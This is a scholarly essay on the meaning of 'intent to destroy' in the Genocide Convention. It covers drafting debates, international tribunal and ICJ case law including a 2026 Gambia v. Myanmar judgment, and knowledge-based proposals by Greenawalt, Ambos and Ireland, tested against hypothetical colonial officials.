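International courts take "destroy" to mean physical or biological destruction, so the perpetrator must intend that the group's members die or that the group stop reproducing. According to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal Intent to Destroy*, both sides accepted this reading in the most recent case before the International Court of Justice. A government therefore lacks the required intent if it bans a people's language and scatters them among strangers but means them to live on as individuals. Judges may still treat an attack on a group's culture as evidence that the attacker also wanted its members dead.

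"In whole or in part" describes what the person intends, not what he achieves. Someone who sets out to destroy a group and kills only twenty people before the police stop him has committed genocide. Courts have added that the part must be substantial, which they judge by its size, its share of the whole group and its importance to the group's survival. How the group is defined matters a great deal in colonial cases. The people of one river valley may be a tiny fraction of all Native Americans, but if they form a nation of their own, someone who tries to kill them all intends to destroy a whole group.

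"As such" means that the killer targets the group itself and picks his victims because they belong to it. In *Niyitegeka* (2004), the appeals judges of the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda held that the phrase separates genocide from ordinary mass murder, but does not prevent a conviction if the killer also had other motives.

Clause (c) comes closest to describing how most colonised people died. In its 1998 *Akayesu* judgment, the Rwanda tribunal said the clause covers methods that do not kill people immediately but are ultimately meant to destroy them physically. Its examples were a subsistence diet, systematic expulsion from homes and cutting essential medical services below the minimum. The International Court of Justice later gave a similar list, which included exhausting people through overwork. Prosecutors do not have to show that the conditions actually destroyed anyone.

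The word "calculated" can mean "designed", but older English lawyers also used it to mean "likely", as in a label "calculated to deceive". The equally authoritative French text has *devant entraîner*, roughly "bound to bring about", which describes the conditions more than anyone's plans. A lawyer could therefore argue that (c) covers rations so small that the group is bound to starve, whatever the official who set them hoped for. That would prove only the act, and the lawyer would still have to show the intent to destroy the group.

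### What the drafters argued about

The United Nations Secretariat produced the first draft in 1947 with the help of three experts, including Lemkin. It already required a purpose of destroying the group or preventing its preservation or development. But its version of clause (c) covered conditions "likely to result in" debilitation or death, through lack of housing, food, hygiene or medical care, or through excessive work. In the spring of 1948 a committee of seven states changed this to conditions "aimed at causing their deaths", and "calculated to bring about" followed that autumn. This move from likelihood towards purpose weakens the argument that (c) covers deaths that officials merely foresaw.

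The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, then argued about intent. The Soviet Union proposed replacing the reference to intent with wording about acts "aimed at" a group's physical destruction. The French delegate supported the change because he feared that people would otherwise escape by pleading that they had no such intent, but the committee kept the word "intent".

Delegates disagreed more sharply over motive. The committee of seven had defined genocide as destroying a group on grounds of its members' origin, religion or political opinion. Britain wanted to remove this list because a defendant could say he had killed for some other reason, such as profit. New Zealand wanted to keep it because modern bombing might destroy whole groups, and people might call that genocide if the definition didn't list motives. Venezuela then suggested replacing the list with the words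 "as such". Delegates adopted the change but disagreed about what it meant. Some thought they had removed motive from the definition, and others thought "as such" had kept it in.

That ambiguity is less serious for colonial history than it seems, because settlers who kill a people for its land still intend to destroy that people. Britain objected because defendants would argue otherwise.

Two other votes narrowed the Convention in ways that matter more. The committee rejected, by a large majority, Syria's proposal to add a further genocidal act, forcing members of a group to abandon their homes to escape the threat of ill-treatment. It also voted 25 to 16, with four abstentions, to remove cultural genocide, which earlier drafts had included and Lemkin thought essential. Under those drafts, a government could have committed genocide by banning a group's language in schools or destroying its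 libraries and places of worship. The majority for removal included Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, all of which still had colonies, and the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Brazil, whose governments ruled over Indigenous peoples. Some delegates said they feared that minorities would use the provision to resist assimilation.

A Greek proposal restored the forcible transfer of children as clause (e). Scholars who find that the Convention fits colonialism badly can reasonably argue that several of the states that shaped it had an interest in that result. This is a good reason to consider other definitions, but it does not change what the treaty means.

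### Special intent in the criminal tribunals

For almost fifty years no international court convicted anyone of genocide. In 1993 and 1994 the United Nations Security Council set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda, and their judges had to work out what "intent to destroy" meant in practice.

The Rwanda tribunal was the first international court to convict someone of genocide. The defendant, Jean-Paul Akayesu, was the mayor of Taba, a commune where Hutu killers murdered at least 2,000 Tutsi in 1994. The judges defined special intent as the state of mind of someone who "clearly seeks" the result, and added that without a confession they would have to infer it. They listed facts that could support the inference, including other crimes systematically directed against the same group, the scale of the atrocities, and whether the attackers deliberately targeted members of one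 group and left others alone.

Goran Jelisić killed prisoners at a camp in the Bosnian town of Brčko in 1992, called himself the "Serb Adolf" and told detainees that he hated Muslims and wanted to kill them. The trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia still acquitted him of genocide. They thought he had killed at random, out of a disturbed personality, and noted that he had let some prisoners go. In 2001 the appeals judges found that the trial judges had ended that part of the case too early, but they did not order a new trial. They also held that special intent means that a person "seeks to achieve" the destruction of a group, that a personal motive such as profit does not rule out such intent, and that a plan is useful evidence but not a requirement of the crime.

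*Krstić* (2004) is the case most like Official B's. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, sent most of the women, children and old people away on buses and murdered more than 7,000 men and boys. General Radislav Krstić commanded the corps whose area included Srebrenica. He knew that members of the army's main staff meant to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica, and he allowed them to use his troops. The appeals judges held that this knowledge alone could not support an inference that he shared their intent. They replaced his conviction for taking part in genocide with one for aiding and abetting it, and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

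Two other points in *Krstić* help the prosecution. The roughly 40,000 Muslims of Srebrenica were a small percentage of Bosnia's Muslims, but the judges counted them as a substantial part of the group because of the town's strategic position and its prominence as a United Nations safe area. The defence also argued that an army that wanted to destroy this community would not have put its women and children on buses. The judges replied that the officers may have spared them because the world was watching, and that with the men dead and everyone else gone, the community had little chance of re-establishing itself. So letting some people live does not prove that a government had no intent to destroy the group.

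### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states and does not try individuals. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it considered killings, camps, sieges and expulsions across Bosnia between 1992 and 1995. It decided that charges this grave need "fully conclusive" evidence. Bosnia could prove special intent by showing a general plan or a pattern of conduct, but only if the pattern "could only point to the existence of such intent".

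In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) the Court explained that intent to destroy the group must be the only inference that could *reasonably* be drawn from the conduct, since a far-fetched alternative can always be found. The judges first establish what happened, then consider what could explain it and discard explanations that do not fit the evidence. If a reasonable explanation without that intent remains, the claim fails, even if the judges think genocide more likely.

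In 2007 the Court found that the Srebrenica massacre met this test. The soldiers already controlled the town and held the men prisoner, so they did not need to shoot thousands of captives to win the battle or empty the area. The Court did not hold Serbia responsible for the massacre, because the killers were not acting on Serbia's behalf, but it found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and to punish it. There were also massacres and brutal camps elsewhere in Bosnia, but the judges thought an aim of driving Muslims out to create Serb territory could explain them. They held that forcible displacement is not in itself destruction, and cited the defeat of Syria's proposal in 1948.

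Croatia's claim failed for the same reason. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed many Croats and seriously harmed others, which satisfied clauses (a) and (b), but it thought the forces wanted Croats to leave. The judges also observed that the attackers had not used their chances to destroy a substantial part of the group. Croatia alleged 12,500 deaths in regions where 1.7 to 1.8 million Croats lived, about 0.7 percent. Serbia's counterclaim, over a Croatian offensive in 1995, also failed.

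In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* described the two rules, that evidence must be conclusive and that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, as structurally designed to make findings of genocide rare. Six months later, the Court made its first such finding against a state.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's forces began what they called clearance operations in the north of the state. The Gambia, a Muslim-majority country in West Africa, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019. It had suffered no injury itself, but any party to the Convention may sue another for breaking it.

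The Court gave judgment on 19 November 2026. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide that cites the judgment by paragraph, the Court accepted that the operations had killed at least 10,000 people, that more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and that about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. They also found that it had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks (nine to six) and had failed to punish those responsible (eleven to four). They rejected the claim that it had publicly incited private persons to commit genocide (fourteen to one).

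The Gambia had no document ordering the destruction of the Rohingya. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, in *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, reports that it relied on indicators from the Croatian case: the scale, nature and gravity of the attacks, and the targeting of one group. In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges considered four sets of facts:

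| Factor | What the Court examined |
|---|---|
| General context | Discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forcible displacement |
| Selective targeting | Attacks on Rohingya villages, and the resettlement of other communities on the cleared land |
| Attacks on the group's foundations | Sexual violence and the targeting of children |
| System and scale | How organised the attacks were and how many people they affected |

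deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, gives some of the detail. Soldiers destroyed Rohingya homes and left other people's homes in the same places untouched. The judges found it hard to explain the attacks on children by anything except their membership of the group. They also put the share of Myanmar's Rohingya whom the security forces had killed with genocidal intent at 1.2 percent.

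Myanmar said it had been fighting terrorists. The judges accepted that the attacks on its posts had happened, but found much of what its forces did inconsistent with a counter-insurgency campaign. Green thinks that even a policy of expulsion would not explain the facts, since soldiers systematically shot at people who were already running away. These shootings are the strongest evidence of intent to destroy, because an army that only wants people gone has little reason to shoot them as they leave. The burning and resettlement of villages are weaker evidence. They show that the government did not want the Rohingya back, which we would expect whether it aimed to expel them or destroy them.

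According to deHahn, the claim under clause (c) failed because the Court did not find enough evidence that Myanmar's restrictions on basic goods and essential services would produce destructive conditions of life. The guide agrees that The Gambia failed to prove one of the four acts it had alleged, but it cites paragraph 372, which closes both the discussion of births under clause (d) and the Court's whole discussion of the acts. The two accounts may therefore refer to different claims. If deHahn is right, the claim that most resembles colonial deaths from hunger and disease is the one that failed, even though the judges were otherwise convinced of an intent to destroy.

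### More than one aim

The Court also held that a government cannot escape a finding of genocidal intent by showing that it wanted something else too, such as land or revenge. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that the majority and the dissenters agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but can exist alongside other aims. He thinks courts should ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and, if it does, whether that explanation excludes an intent to destroy.

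If a colonial army kills most of a people and settlers then occupy the land, the army's wish for land does not rule out genocide, because it could also have intended to destroy the people. But if the wish for land alone is enough to explain everything the army did, its conduct does not prove that intent, and the claim of genocide fails. The ruling on mixed aims therefore removes a bad defence but does not make intent much easier to prove.

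The six dissenters (Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress) relied on an explanation of this kind. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. About seventy people escaped to Bangladesh for each person killed, which gives their view some support. Collective punishment could also explain much of the cruelty that displacement does not, because soldiers who want revenge on a whole population may rape women and kill children without aiming to destroy the group. But the same forces had burned the villages, cleared the ruins and brought in other settlers, which looks more organised than revenge.

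### Did the Court lower the bar?

Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, wrote in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on the day of the judgment that the majority had followed the Bosnian and Croatian cases, though at times only superficially. After reading the separate opinions, he concluded in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court had not changed the definition of genocidal intent, apart from "a bit of interpretative loosening", and had kept both the high standard of proof and the strict test for inferences. But he thought the Court had assessed the evidence substantially more flexibly than before, and that the dissenters were partly right to say so.

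The death tolls suggest the same thing. In 2015 the judges treated alleged deaths of about 0.7 percent of the Croats in the affected regions as small, and counted this against an intent to destroy. In 2026 the majority found such intent even though the figure was 1.2 percent. The percentages are not strictly comparable, and the attacks differed in other ways, but the gap between the two figures seems very unlikely to have decided the cases.

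Some of the change is due to the kind of evidence available. In the Yugoslav cases the Court could rely on criminal judgments, and it had good reason to stay consistent with them. For Myanmar it relied mainly on United Nations investigative bodies. Milanovic explains in the second instalment that one of them, a fact-finding mission, had needed only reasonable grounds for its conclusions. The Court therefore treated the mission's reports with some caution, but considered its methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to the reports of a second body, which had collected evidence to the standard of a criminal trial.

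The Court also paid more attention to history than it had in 2015, when it declined to discuss the political and historical origins of the war in Croatia. *Kontext Als Absicht* (Theilen 2026) argues that the Court was more sensitive in the new judgment to the common complaint that genocide law takes violence out of its context, although it did not fully answer it. A historian of colonialism can use the same approach. Decades of laws treating a people as intruders on their own land do not prove that a later massacre was genocidal, but they are relevant to how we should interpret it.

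Milanovic considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, though he says he might not have taken it himself. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical. They argue that the new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection. Their concern is especially relevant to colonial removals, most of which obviously aimed to displace people. Far more of these removals will look genocidal if judges treat burned villages and resettled land as strong evidence of intent to destroy than if they require evidence that displacement cannot explain, as the Court did in 2007 and 2015.

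I would not put much weight on the outcome of one divided case.

### Why the Convention does not reach back

The Convention came into force on 12 January 1951. Under treaty law, a treaty does not bind a state for acts that ended before it became a party, unless the parties intended otherwise. In *Croatia v. Serbia* the Court applied this rule to the Genocide Convention. It found nothing in the text suggesting that states had agreed to answer for earlier events, and its jurisdiction in the case covered only disputes under the Convention. Criminal law similarly holds that nobody should be punished for something that was not a crime when they did it.

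Some lawyers reply that genocide was already a crime before 1948, since the parties "confirm" in Article I that it is one. That argument has some force for the 1940s, but it is much weaker for 1763, when European governments recognised no such crime. It also does not help a claimant who needs the Convention itself to bring a state before the Court.

Colonial policies that continued after 1951 have no such protection. In *Kruger v. Commonwealth* (1997), Aboriginal Australians challenged a 1918 ordinance, arguing that it authorised genocide. Officials in the Northern Territory had used it to take children from their families, in some cases into the 1950s. The High Court of Australia rejected the argument because it found nothing in the ordinance that authorised acts intended to destroy a group.

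Applying the Convention's definition to earlier events is different from enforcing the treaty. In the preamble, the drafters recognised that genocide had inflicted great losses "at all periods of history", so they evidently thought the word could describe the past. The German government drew this distinction in 2021, when it called the killing of the Herero and Nama in German South West Africa between 1904 and 1908 genocide "from today's perspective" but denied that this created a legal duty to pay compensation.

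A historian who calls an episode genocide in this sense is claiming that the same acts, committed with the same intent after 1951, would have met the definition. She does not have to adopt the Court's standard of proof, because the definition concerns what a governor intended and the standard only sets how sure judges must be before they hold a state responsible. If the surviving letters make it 70 percent likely that the governor meant to destroy a people, the claim would fail in The Hague, but she can still write that he committed genocide if she says this is only probable.

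### The five officials in court

Suppose the five officials sent their 10,000 people to the fever valley last year, and these people make up a substantial part of a protected group.

Official A chose the valley because it would kill the people he sent there. If he wanted them dead as members of their group, he has special intent, and sending them there falls under clause (c). His diary makes this easy to prove, but without it, B's wish for farmland would explain all the evidence before the court. The prosecutor would then need evidence that a wish for farmland doesn't explain, such as proof that A had turned down a healthy valley just as close, posted guards to shoot anyone who left, or sent back a wagon of medicine.

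B is certain that thousands will die, but he does not seek their deaths. Under *Jelisić* and *Krstić*, his certainty is not enough for genocidal intent, though supporters of a knowledge-based approach think it should be. A prosecutor could still charge him with forcible transfer as a crime against humanity, and perhaps with extermination, neither of which requires special intent. The ruling on mixed aims does not apply to him, because he has only one aim. If he instead wanted the people dead so that nobody would ever come back to claim the fields, their deaths would be his means of keeping the land, and he would intend to destroy them.

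Neither C, who took a serious risk, nor D, who never noticed one, has special intent. Even if C had *dolus eventualis*, C would only have accepted that the group might be destroyed, and special intent requires seeking to destroy it.

If E keeps everyone in the valley after the first reports of deaths, a prosecutor can begin to cite his inaction as evidence of intent, and each further report strengthens the case against him. But E's lawyer can answer that E did not care whether these people lived or died. If the evidence supports this, indifference is a reasonable explanation for his inaction that does not involve intent to destroy, and E must be acquitted of genocide.

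## Whether knowing that a group will be destroyed should be enough

As courts now read the Genocide Convention, an official who does not care whether a people survives cannot commit genocide, because he is not seeking their destruction. Some lawyers disagree and defend a knowledge-based approach, under which an official has the necessary intent if he knows that his acts further a group's destruction, even if he would have been content for the group to live.

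Public arguments about genocide often confuse this question with questions about evidence. In *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, the law professor Craig Martin (2026) separates the standard of proof, the rule for inferring intent from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or knowledge. Suppose Official B wrote in his diary that thousands of people would die in the valley and that he was sorry about it. The facts would be clear without any inference, but lawyers would still disagree about whether he had committed genocide.

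### Greenawalt's argument

The American lawyer Alexander Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, made the best-known case for counting knowledge. His argument has four steps:

1. The word "intent" does not by itself mean purpose.
2. The drafting history does not show which meaning the states chose in 1948.
3. Requiring purpose works badly when a court has to judge individual people.
4. Courts should therefore let knowledge count as genocidal intent, within limits.

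To support the first step, Greenawalt cites cases older than the Convention. In 1868 an English court convicted a man named Barrett, who had blown up a wall to free two prisoners and killed people living nearby. Barrett did not want to hurt them, but he had foreseen that the explosion would kill or seriously injure someone. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the defendants had printed leaflets urging munitions workers to stop work. They said they wanted to help the Russian Revolution, not to hinder the war against Germany. The US Supreme Court still held that they had "intended" to provoke resistance to the war, because that was the natural consequence of what they did. Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that a person, strictly speaking, intends only what he aims at, though he admitted that lawyers ordinarily used the word to mean mere knowledge of the consequences.

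Lawyers also used "intent" more narrowly, as Greenawalt acknowledges. Burglary means breaking into a building "with intent to" commit a crime inside, and courts require that the burglar actually have that aim. The Convention's phrase "with intent to destroy" looks more like this definition than the rule under which Barrett was convicted. A burglar is guilty even if the police catch him before he has taken anything, just as someone can commit genocide without destroying the group. The US genocide statute goes further and requires "specific intent". Congress may only have been spelling out what "intent" already meant, or it may have added "specific" because "intent" alone left room for knowledge. The first step shows that knowledge is a possible reading of the treaty, but not that it is the natural one.

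Greenawalt concludes that the drafting history does not clearly require either purpose or knowledge. When Lemkin introduced the word "genocide" in 1944, he wrote of a "coordinated plan" with "the aim of annihilating the groups themselves", which favours purpose. But Lemkin then applied the word to many of the Axis powers' measures in occupied Europe, including the confiscation of property, and Greenawalt doubts that all of them could have been part of a plan to destroy a group. He describes the debate of 1948 as vigorous, confused and unresolved. The drafters' move from likelihood towards purpose in clause (c) counts against his conclusion, although that clause concerns one of the acts and not the opening words about intent.

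Most of the argument therefore depends on the third step. Greenawalt thinks the purpose requirement makes sense as a description of a whole genocide but is hard to apply to one person. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot hundreds of Muslim men from Srebrenica at a farm in July 1995. He estimated that he killed about seventy. He said he objected and gave in only because he would otherwise have been shot too. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of murder as a war crime, and prosecutors never charged him with genocide. If genocide requires purpose, many of the men who do the killing may not be guilty of it.

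Governments can also benefit from the intent requirement. The sociologist Leo Kuper recorded two official replies to accusations of genocide in South America. In 1969 Brazil's representative told the United Nations that people who had killed Indigenous Brazilians had acted solely to take their land and so lacked the necessary malice. In 1974 Paraguay's defence minister said of the Aché, a hunter-gatherer people, that there were victims and a victimiser but no intent, and therefore no genocide.

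Brazil's reply is bad even if genocide requires purpose, because people who kill a group to get its land intend the killing as a means. Paraguay's is harder to answer, because a minister can admit the deaths and deny the purpose, and his accusers then have to find a document that he probably never wrote. If knowledge were enough, they could rely on the reports he received. A critic will say that this is a problem of proof, which courts should solve with better rules of evidence rather than by redefining the crime. I think the critic is right about Paraguay, but the argument doesn't work for Erdemović, because the facts of his case are clear enough and the difficulty is in the definition of the crime.

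### The goal or manifest effect of a campaign

Under Greenawalt's fourth step, the defendant must have committed one of the acts in Article II to further a campaign that targets members of a protected group. He must also have known that the "goal or manifest effect" of the campaign was to destroy the group in whole or in part.

"Goal" covers the soldier who knows that his commanders aim to destroy the group. "Manifest effect" covers campaigns that are plainly destroying the group but whose leaders do not aim to destroy it, or whose aim nobody can establish. An effect is manifest if it is evident to people who look, but a defendant can be convicted only if he himself knew about it. An official who failed to notice what everyone else could see would be negligent, but not guilty under Greenawalt's test.

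Official B could well meet this test. He knows that the removal will kill thousands, and if those thousands are a substantial part of the group, he knows that he is destroying it in part. It is harder to decide whether he is furthering a campaign that targets members of the group. One order to clear one district may not be a campaign, but clearing one district after another surely is. The campaign targets the group if it moves Indigenous people and leaves white farmers on equally good land. The settlers whose cattle eat a people's food plants would not meet the test, even if they knew what was happening, because they have no campaign against anybody.

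### A standard that varies with rank

Kai Ambos (2009), in *What does 'intent to destroy' in genocide mean?*, agrees with Greenawalt only about low-level perpetrators, for whom he thinks knowing of the genocidal context in which they act should be enough. He would still require purpose from leaders and middle-ranking organisers.

Ambos begins by separating two mental elements of genocide. The first concerns the act, so a soldier who kills must mean to kill and must know that his victim belongs to a protected group. The second is the intent to destroy that group, though the group does not have to be destroyed for the crime to have been committed.

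This structure helps to explain why rank might matter. The people who plan a campaign decide what it is for, so their purpose makes it genocidal, and a private has no say in that. Whether he knew what he was helping with seems more important than whether he wanted the group to disappear. On Ambos's view, a private can be convicted only if somebody above him had the purpose and he knowingly helped carry it out. This offers a reply to a private who complains that the law is stricter with him than with his general.

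The International Criminal Court's judges noted the knowledge-based approach in 2009, when they first considered an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. According to Ambos, they kept to the traditional approach for leaders and declined at that stage to include genocide in the warrant. Claus Kress, one of the six dissenters in the Myanmar case, had defended a knowledge-based approach for individual perpetrators in academic articles many years earlier. That view is consistent with his dissent, because someone can think a soldier needs only to know of a plan to destroy a group and also think The Gambia failed to prove there was one.

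For colonial history, Ambos's version gives almost the opposite result from Greenawalt's. B ordered the removal, so he counts as a leader, and he lacks genocidal intent because he did not seek the deaths. His soldiers lack it too, however well they understand what will happen in the valley, because nobody above them has a plan to destroy the group for them to know about. Under Ambos's proposal, courts would convict more of the people who carry out a deliberate genocide. Deaths that everyone foresaw but nobody sought would count as genocide only because of the words "manifest effect" in Greenawalt's test.

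### Ireland's wording

Ireland took up the argument at the International Court of Justice, where any party to a treaty may intervene in a case to explain how it thinks the Court should interpret that treaty. It intervened in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 20 December 2024 and in South Africa's case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza on 6 January 2025. Its foreign minister, Micheál Martin, had said that Ireland would ask the Court to broaden its interpretation of genocide because a very narrow one encouraged impunity.

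Ireland submitted that it is enough if a perpetrator goes ahead when he "knows (or should know)" that the "natural and probable consequence" of his acts is to destroy the group or contribute to its destruction, even if that is not his purpose.

The words "should know" set a lower standard than knowledge, because someone who should have known a thing but didn't was at most negligent. Official D, who never thought about fever, could be guilty of genocide under the ordinary meaning of Ireland's words.

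Even "knows" is a weaker requirement than it looks, because under Ireland's wording a person need only know that destruction is a probable consequence. An official who believes that a removal has a 60 percent chance of destroying a people knows that their destruction is probable. But he is far from practically certain of it, so under the *Model Penal Code* he would be reckless.

A sympathetic lawyer could read Ireland more narrowly. "Proceeds regardless" suggests that the perpetrator is aware of something and carries on anyway, which does not describe D. Perhaps Ireland meant to cover wilful blindness, as when a governor orders his doctor to stop sending figures. But a rule against wilful blindness would have covered that governor without the words "should know", and would not have covered D.

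International law does use similar words elsewhere. A military commander can be liable at the International Criminal Court for his troops' crimes if he should have known about them. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But both rules concern a failure to stop someone else's crime, and the person committing it must still have the required intent, whereas Ireland applied the phrase to committing genocide.

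Ireland did not dispute the meaning of "destroy". Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) notes that none of the intervening states challenged the Court's view that the destruction must be physical or biological. The article also criticises the Court for borrowing mechanically from criminal tribunals, a criticism that bears on Ireland's argument too. Criminal law is cautious about convicting people of the gravest crimes partly because a conviction may mean life in prison. A state can't go to prison, so a lawyer might accept a purpose standard for Official B and a lower one for the government that employed him. But the Convention has a single definition for both, and Ireland's wording referred to perpetrators generally.

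### What became of Ireland's proposal

Eleven states intervened in the Myanmar case, according to The Dublin Channel's *Court finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*. Ireland welcomed the result, but the Court did not adopt Ireland's test. Milanovic found no real change in the definition of genocidal intent, and none of the six main conclusions he listed in EJIL: Talk! involves a knowledge standard.

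The judges' approach supports him. The International Court of Justice devoted paragraphs 444 to 468 of the judgment to whether other inferences could explain Myanmar's conduct. If knowledge had been enough, the judges would have had much less reason to consider this, because an army that wants only to drive people out can still know that it is destroying them. The dissent depended on the same question. So Ireland's proposal failed in effect, whether or not any judge addressed it explicitly. However, Milanovic reports that the judges disagreed somewhat about what genocidal intent is, especially for states, so one or two may have been more sympathetic to Ireland's proposal than the Court was.

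Powderly (2026) gives Ireland considerable credit in *Ireland made a major contribution to the ICJ's Myanmar judgment*, but a state can contribute to a judgment in several ways, so this does not imply that the Court accepted "should know". He also expects a similar finding against Israel, but not before 2031. Legal experts told the Cyprus Mail (*Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel*, 2026) that the judgment strengthens South Africa's case because it allows genocidal intent to coexist with a military objective. That would help South Africa even under a purpose standard, so a judgment against Israel would not in itself show that the Court had adopted Ireland's view.

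### Reading intent as structure

*Reframing Genocide* (2025) proposes reading intent as structural context. This is a more radical change than Ireland's, because Ireland's test still concerns what a perpetrator knew or should have known. Under this reading, a court could look for intent in land laws, ration systems and the way a government's policies fit together, and would not have to ask what any official was thinking.

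Clause (c) of Article II suits this approach best. Theilen points out that it depends less on individual attacks than the other clauses, so it can better capture structural aspects. He cites the legal scholar Ntina Tzouvala, who thinks it allows a court to consider everything that keeps people alive at a basic level, from physical infrastructure and services to human relationships and the natural environment. A government can ruin all of these without ordering any killings.

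But clause (c) defines an act, and the intent to destroy is a separate requirement. In 2026 the Court used context only as evidence of what Myanmar intended, just as a husband's history of threats can help show that he meant to kill his wife. Under the structural proposal, the context would itself count as intent. Intent would then no longer distinguish a system built to destroy a people from one that destroys them by accident.

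Supporters of a structural reading can reply that they are judging the system and not its officials. That is a reasonable aim, and historians have developed theories that do this, but it is harder under a treaty that is also used to send people to prison. All five officials might have worked for the same colonial system, and the structural account gives no reason to treat any of them differently, even E, who could not have known about the fever.

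### Objections to a knowledge standard

The treaty's wording is the most obvious obstacle. Even if "intent" is ambiguous, the words "as such" seem to require that the perpetrator be hostile to the group, and B is hostile to no one. He would have cleared the plain whoever lived there. Greenawalt's requirement that the campaign target members of the group partly answers this. A government can pick people out because they belong to a group without aiming to destroy the group, and an official who knows that this selective policy is killing them is not just indifferent to a random collection of individuals. If B would have cleared out white farmers in the same way, this answer fails, and the charge should fail too. The difficulty is more serious for Ireland's test, which repeated the words "as such" but did not separately require a campaign.

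Other critics appeal to fair labelling, the principle that the name of a crime should describe what the offender did. If A and B are both guilty of genocide, the name no longer shows which of them set out to destroy a people. Supporters can reply that murder in American law covers both killing on purpose and killing with extreme indifference to life, and most people seem to accept this. They can add that the present law also mislabels people, since a man who shoots seventy prisoners, knowing that his commanders mean to wipe out their community, may count as an accomplice to genocide or as no party to it.

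I find this reply convincing for Erdemović and less so for B. The killings Erdemović took part in were genocide because of what other people were trying to do, so the label is accurate. Nobody in B's colony was trying to destroy a people. To call what happened there genocide, we have to give up the idea that genocide is an attempt to destroy a people, which is the main thing that separates it from other mass killing.

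The word "genocide" may lose its force if it covers too much. Cohen and Shany already have a similar worry about the Court's new handling of evidence. Changing the definition would go much further, because it would include governments that admittedly had no wish to destroy anyone. Nearly every large colonial removal after the first few could count as genocide, since officials had by then seen what removals did. A supporter may answer that a crime doesn't become less serious by being common, and that if colonial governments often did this, we should want to know. That seems right, but states also have a duty to prevent genocide, and they are less likely to take that duty seriously if it applies to every policy with a predictably terrible result.

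The objection about war is the hardest for Ireland. Commanders often know that an attack will kill civilians, and the law of war permits some of those attacks if the expected deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Milanovic explains in his second EJIL: Talk! article that, according to the Court, a killing can count as a genocidal act under clause (a) even if the law of war allows it. This causes few problems while genocide also requires a purpose of destroying the group. But if knowledge were enough, an army fighting a long war in crowded cities might obey every rule of war and still commit genocide, because its generals knew that a substantial part of the enemy nation would die.

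Governments have argued over an extreme case of this kind, the use of nuclear weapons. When the International Court of Justice considered these weapons in 1996, some states said that using them would be genocide because of the number of people they would kill. The Court replied that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant only if the attacker had the required intent towards a group as such. Judge Weeramantry dissented and asked what genocide could mean if it did not cover killing a million to a billion people.

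Greenawalt can partly defend his test, because it excludes most wars. A campaign against an enemy's army does not target members of a national group merely because they live near the targets. A siege is less clear. A general who cuts off a city's food to make the garrison surrender is targeting everyone inside, and he may know that the civilians will die first. Under Greenawalt's test he could be guilty of genocide if the civilians are a substantial part of a protected group, and many people would accept that. Ireland's wording does not require that the group's members be targeted, and the phrase "contribute to the destruction" makes it even broader.

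### Extermination and Article 30

Lawyers who reject the knowledge-based approach can still charge B with extermination, a crime against humanity. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, extermination includes intentionally inflicting conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". The statute's examples are depriving people of food and medicine.

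Prosecutors have to prove that the killing was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, that a state or organisation had a policy of carrying out such an attack, and that the accused knew about the attack. They do not have to prove an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or that the victims belonged to one. Forcing a population from its land can count as an attack even if no weapons are used, so B's removal would probably qualify.

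The mental element comes from Article 30 of the statute, which requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. Under that article, awareness of what "will occur in the ordinary course of events" counts as intent, so B intends the deaths in the valley even though he regrets them. His lawyer could still argue that he did not "calculate" the conditions to destroy anyone. Whether that argument succeeds depends, as with clause (c) of the Genocide Convention, on whether the word means "designed" or "likely".

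Official C, who only sees a serious risk, is probably not guilty. In *Bemba* (2009), the International Criminal Court's judges read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty and held that neither recklessness nor *dolus eventualis* was enough. The earlier tribunals had no Article 30 and disagreed with each other. In *Kayishema and Ruzindana* (1999), trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal thought even gross negligence about the deaths could be enough for extermination, provided the person knew his conduct was part of a mass killing. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected both recklessness and gross negligence in *Stakić* (2003).

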